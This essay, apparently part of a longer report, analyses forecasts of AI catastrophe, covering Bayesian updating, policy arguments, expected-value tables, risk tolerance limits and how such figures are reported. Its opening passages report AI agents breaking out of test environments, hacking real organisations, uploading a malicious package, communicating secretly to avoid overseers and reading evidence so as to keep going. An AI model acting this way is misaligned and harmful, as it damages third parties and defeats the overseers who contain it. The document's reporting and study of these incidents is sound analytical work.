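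It does not meet the definitions in the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI was still able to shut down the unreleased model, and did so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never moved their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) off OpenAI's computers.

After the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which the models had broken into real organisations' systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

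Such incidents can be evidence of an AI system's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do when it has the chance). The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could carry out a real intrusion without human direction. Whether this capability was new is disputed. Willison (2026) quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who believes a freely available model from 2025 could have done much the same with suitable tools, and that the only surprise was the weakness of OpenAI's test environment.

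The evidence about propensity is harder to interpret, and Anthropic revised its own interpretation. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When researchers reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

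How strong the propensity looks depends on which runs are counted. Three incidents occurred in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The first rate is low mostly because the opportunity rarely arose. A forecaster needs both kinds of rate, because opportunities will multiply as companies give agents more access. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

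The four Claude incidents also count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence, because they all happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built, with the same kind of mistake. In all four, the models were still trying to solve the exercise and showed no sign of a goal beyond it.

### Why people drew different conclusions

Three people who all start at 10% can see the same incidents and end up far apart, depending on how surprising they find them:

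| How the person saw such incidents beforehand | Chance if people will lose control | Chance if they won't | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to happen either way | 98% | 95% | 10.3% |
| Likely, but more so if AI is dangerous | 90% | 60% | 14.3% |
| Very unlikely unless AI is dangerous | 50% | 5% | 53% |

Toner (2026), who wrote *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, had evidently expected something like it. So had Scott Alexander, who writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that AI systems had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so the combination was no surprise. People who expected such an incident barely revise their forecasts when it happens, and the same is true of someone who agrees with Ptacek. These people may have started from very different figures, so a small revision doesn't show how worried a person is.

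The essay *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a large revision. Its author had put p(doom) at 5% to 15%, mostly by gut feeling, and had thought it ridiculous that an AI system might decide to escape during a laboratory test. After the attack, the author came to expect serious loss of control unless society changes course, but still thought a sufficient change more likely than not. The revision is partly justified, because an event the author had dismissed had now occurred. But the essay also attributes it to the vividness of the incident, which is not evidence under Bayes' theorem. If the arguments were already good in June, the author should have accepted more of them then.

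People also disagreed about what the limited damage meant. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander objects to the economist Tyler Cowen being reassured by it, which he compares to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison is fair for a first incident. If the first incident would be mild 90% of the time with a dangerous technology and 99% of the time with a safe one, a mild first incident is only weak evidence of safety. Dozens of incidents without serious harm would be stronger evidence.

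Others blamed the test rather than the model. Experts whom AFP interviewed for Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) suggested cutting the internet connection entirely or treating test environments like laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research replied, in effect, that the models had understood OpenAI's wishes and ignored them. Both views can be right, since better containment lowers the chance of a repeat, but the models' tendency to break out still matters wherever containment fails.

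Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects more dismissive reactions: that the attack was marketing, that software has no intentions, and that the models were copying hacker stories from their training data. If the attack were marketing, it would be weaker evidence, but OpenAI had little to gain from attacking a partner and failing to notice for days. The other two claims are about why the models acted as they did, and should change a forecast only if they change what the forecaster expects such models to do next.

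On the worried side, Alexander asks whether an AI system would trick a company's staff, cover its tracks or resist being switched off, and how long it will be before one escapes its servers and acts to evade human control. The answers could make matters look worse. Political news can also change forecasts on this side. Kokotajlo became more hopeful after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to make it possible to pace AI development. Alexander reckons this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance that humanity survives by a few percentage points.

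The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussion said that a real demonstration of AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would change their views. The 2026 incidents were only part of such a demonstration, since the agents escaped but did not copy themselves. Anthropic considered its own incidents a more severe form of familiar misbehaviour, partly because each involved a single model that did not try to evade oversight. At OpenAI, however, the agents communicated secretly through message boards, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

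It is less clear what would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. AI as Normal Technology describes their thesis as a causal account of how AI and society interact, which does not depend on any specific impact. No single break-in could refute that, although a sudden leap in AI's power presumably would, since they reject such scenarios. Ptacek's claim is much easier to check, because someone could give a 2025 model the same tools and a similar test environment and see whether it gets out.

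## Reporting the figure and using it in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they republished in October 2026, they accept such forecasts as academic work and say they may help private decision-makers. But they think a government that restricts AI because of a 10% figure is relying on a guess.

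### The argument against using the number

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic, and they argue that all three fail for AI.

The first is induction from past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough for business. Attempts to build reference classes for an AI takeover give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide any evidence about whether people could build superintelligence or lose control of it.

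The second is deduction from an accepted theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that is right, it doesn't show whether people would lose control.

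That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record does not justify trusting it here, because no record covers anything like AI catastrophe and scoring rules barely penalise overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster is better.

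The trillion figure assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. Someone who gives 1% to each of 500 events should expect about five to happen. If those forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. People can therefore detect this bias, but a good result on 500 other rare events would not show that the forecaster understands AI.

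Their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on scoring. A government that acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and it should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy's burdens are large and fall unevenly. If a government banned companies from releasing models that anyone can download, the people who rely on those models would bear the burden of preventing a speculative harm.

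Officials can misunderstand a forecaster even when the forecast is a number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, counted herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

### Testing the replies

Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defended explicit probabilities soon after the essay first appeared. She pointed out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they do not say by how much.

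Hickman's best evidence is a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Users put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article saying that Russia would not invade. This example is a good reason to use numbers even when the reference class is unclear, but it is much weaker support for forecasts of loss of control, because these forecasters had practised on many other political questions and soon found out whether they were right.

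Hickman also imagines two people who learn that an AI-assisted cyberattack has shut down the US power grid for a day. One had given this an 80% chance and raises their estimate of existential risk from 10% to 10.2%. The other had given it a 1% chance and raises their estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand. The sizes of these revisions reflect how differently the two had expected events to go.

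However, the second person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives one in 100,000, which is already ten times their original total. To be consistent, their estimate after the attack could have been no higher than one in 10,000. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had gone from "negligible" to "worrying".

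A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it. They partly answer this in a footnote that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible rule for deciding without evidence, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. One could also put the burden on the companies, because the public hasn't agreed to bear the risk of what they build.

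Another reader noted that a policy decision depends on how much a measure would change the risk. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk would be close to zero, but they would still need to prepare. For AI, "no mitigation" is hard even to define, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product.

A low forecast may also assume the very policies it is used to argue against. A commenter on an article by Hanania suspects that some optimists expect governments to restrict AI, in which case their optimism is no argument against restrictions. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving one probability with a particular measure in place and one without it, as the Delphi panel did for its 24 AI risks.

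### Expected value

The most direct way to use a probability is to multiply it by what is at stake. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, considers whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Here 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000.

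In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person. If the danger from AI falls within the next 20 years, a country could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

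Suppose a government can choose between two measures. Safeguards, such as emergency powers to shut down data centres, cost $500 per person and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. A long halt to AI development costs $50,000 per person and removes six tenths. These costs and risk reductions are invented, but the table uses Jones's value of $100,000 for each percentage point of risk. It adds the cost of each measure to the expected loss from the remaining risk.

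| Risk if the government does nothing | Do nothing | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,500 | $54,000 |
| 0.9% | $90,000 | $81,500 | $86,000 |
| 1.1% | $110,000 | $99,500 | $94,000 |
| 3% | $300,000 | $270,500 | $170,000 |

Safeguards are the better choice if the risk is 0.9% and the halt is better if it is 1.1%, but no forecaster of AI can reliably tell those two risks apart. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts for extinction by 2100 fall on either side of this threshold, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The choice is just as sensitive to how much of the risk the halt would remove. If it removed only 35%, the halt would not be the better choice until the risk reached about 2%.

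Another comment on Hanania's article claims that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because people should try to make either one far smaller. That is true in this example, since the halt is the better choice at both probabilities. But if the halt cost $500,000 per person, the dividing line would be about 10%, and the two forecasts would support different choices. The claim fails for any measure whose dividing line lies between 2% and 17%.

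A government also has to weigh what AI might bring. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With one, everyone dies immediately with probability p, and otherwise a well-aligned AI delivers much faster growth. The planner is indifferent when:

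p = 1 − W₀ / W_A

W₀ is total welfare without the takeover, and W_A is total welfare if the takeover goes well. With 30% growth and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 45% if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. It falls to 0.28% or 0.001% if extra consumption loses its value faster. (The text of the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table has the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

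The two small figures depend heavily on how far consumption already exceeds the minimum needed to survive. The published results imply that it is about 47,000 times that minimum today, which leaves little welfare to gain. If it were 100 times the minimum, the same formula would give a middle figure of about 6% instead of 0.28%. A planner who was sure that the risk was 2% would then accept the gamble instead of rejecting it.

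In an expected-value calculation, a tiny probability of an enormous loss can also outweigh everything else. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, a measure that reduced its chance by one in a billion would save ten million lives in expectation, which would count for more than saving a million people today with certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

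Shulman and Thornley agree that governments can't rely on the value of the far future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes. Counting only present people, as in the example, prevents tiny probabilities from justifying large spending, since removing a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $1 per person. But this approach doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about evidence, because a 1% risk is still enough to justify drastic measures, and they don't believe anyone can establish that figure.

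### Precaution

A government that follows the precautionary principle acts when a threat is plausible and severe enough, without waiting for proof or a precise probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the international-law version of the principle to AI. It argues that the principle could in theory require regulation even though scientists still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

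In 2013, the economists Grant and Quiggin offered a more formal reason for precaution, which *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) develops. Sometimes people understand the consequences of one option well, while those of the other depend on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks makes the second option look better than it is. Suppose that releasing an AI system has a weighted advantage of 5 units across the foreseeable outcomes, and that unforeseen outcomes have a weight of 10%. Holding the system back is still better if release would be more than 50 units worse in the unforeseen cases. The argument depends on the assumption that most surprises are unpleasant, and AI could also bring unexpected benefits.

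The precautionary principle still needs a threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses the principle for AI systems that might be able to suffer, and argues that nobody can apply it confidently without knowing whether a system meets the threshold. Verbal grades don't remove this difficulty, since Uuk and colleagues' "weakly plausible" would satisfy a rule that requires some credible evidence of loss of control, but not one that requires strong evidence.

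The principle can also support opposite policies. Halting AI might leave diseases uncured or give the lead to a less careful country, and someone could call those threats plausible and severe too. The paper on consciousness avoids most of this conflict by limiting precaution to measures that sacrifice relatively little. Under that limit, though, the principle might support the safeguards in the example but not the halt.

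### Measures that work across a range

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit many possible risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The safeguards in the example come close to meeting this standard, because they are better than doing nothing whenever the risk is above 0.05%.

An accurate forecast may not help a government choose between policies. Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, even if a forecast correctly put the chance of losing control of AI at 10%, a government could not tell from that figure whether to fund alignment research or prepare to cut off computing power.

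In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) base planning on what a government would have to be able to do. They warn against preparing only for the most likely threat. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19.

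For loss of control and three other threats, they choose scenarios for their variety rather than their likelihood. They then ask which powers and skills responding to each scenario would require. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down.

In a small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright, under which mobilising institutions was useful in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32%. If the pattern holds, governments could begin work on these two measures before they agree on how likely loss of control is. But the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more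 than twice. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with half of them might be little better off than one with none.

The choice of scenarios can reintroduce probabilities without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if every scenario counts equally, the types of threat with more scenarios get more weight. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

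A range of probabilities has the same weakness. Suppose the government in the example wants to limit how much worse its choice could be than the best option. If the risk ranges from 0.1% to 3%, it should choose the halt, which is at most $44,500 per person worse than the best option, compared with $100,500 for the safeguards. If the range ends at 1.5%, the safeguards are at most $25,500 worse and become the better choice. People who disagree about the probability can therefore also disagree about where the range should end.

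### Tolerance limits from other industries

Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a limit on risk in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

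There is no agreed limit on acceptable risk from AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society first has to decide how much risk it will accept for the benefits. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, such as the point at which a model could help an amateur make a weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for never explicitly stating its risk tolerance, and asks for a maximum expressed as probability and severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no single method that suits every industry, but suggests that subjective probabilities could help where experts disagree about the likelihood.

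A risk limit borrowed from another field can be meaningless if it is expressed in the wrong unit. If companies ran ten million AI agents around the clock, the agents would work about 88 billion hours a year. A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would then allow about 88 catastrophes a year.

The nuclear limits of 0.01% and 0.0001% a year are easier to compare with forecasts, because if everyone died, each person's risk of death would equal the chance of extinction. The table converts some earlier forecasts to yearly rates.

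| Forecast | Rate per year | By the British nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.00001% | Broadly acceptable |
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.005% | Between the limits |
| AI experts, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.04% | Unacceptable |
| Ord, existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 0.11% | Unacceptable |

These limits are lenient when applied to AI. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 means about 800,000 expected deaths a year, and risk analysts treat events that kill many people at once separately from the risk to one person.

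A risk limit can't settle the dispute, because the judgement still depends on who is asked and what period the question covers. Experience can't settle it soon either, since it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year.

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI requires companies to add a safety margin for uncertainty. If a regulator lowered the upper nuclear limit to a tenth of its value, even the superforecasters' figure for 2100 would exceed it. The decision would then depend less on which forecasters the regulator believed, but the regulator would have to justify the margin to the public. Limits would be easier to enforce for failures that companies can count, such as agents that leave a test environment.

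### What to report

Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to present AI risk estimates so that people can use them without forgetting the uncertainty. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, warns that most non-technical people who hear 10% from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. A forecaster can prevent some of these misunderstandings by reporting seven things:

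| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The outcome, and whether AI has to cause it | A reader takes disempowerment for extinction |
| End date | A calendar date, or a period after a named event | A decade becomes "by 2030" |
| Conditions | What governments and companies do | A reader takes a forecast without regulation for one of what will happen |
| Method | Past cases, a model, steps or personal judgement | A hunch sounds like a measurement |
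| Range | How far the forecaster's own estimate could reasonably vary, or how far respondents disagree | A guess looks precise |
| Pooling rule | Whose answers, and which average | A median of 25% and a mean of 34% look like different surveys |
| What would change it | Evidence that would raise it and evidence that would lower it | Nobody can tell whether later news should matter |

Like the Los Angeles Times, Shendruk (2026) shortens Hubinger's decade in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, giving the deadline as 2030. The range matters even when a forecaster explains the reasoning at length. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raises an estimate that was 3.38% about a year earlier. New evidence may justify the increase, but two decimal places suggest far more precision than such a forecast can have.

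Geoffrey Hinton's remarks in a recent BBC interview show how much a public statement can leave out. As Harford reports them, Hinton suggested that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Written out to the same standard, with nothing added, the statement becomes:

| Item | Hinton's statement |
|---|---|
| Event | "Doom", not defined |
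| End date | Not stated |
| Conditions | Not stated |
| Method | Not stated; Hinton says nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate |
| Probability and range | 10% is "not unreasonable"; no range stated |
| Pooling rule | None; one person's view |
| What would change it | Not stated |

A journalist who filled the first gap with extinction, because Hinton has elsewhere given 10% to 20% for that, would be combining two statements that may refer to different events. "Not unreasonable" also doesn't mean that 10% is Hinton's own best estimate, so a headline such as "Hinton sees a 10% chance of human extinction" would add both an event and a commitment to what he said.
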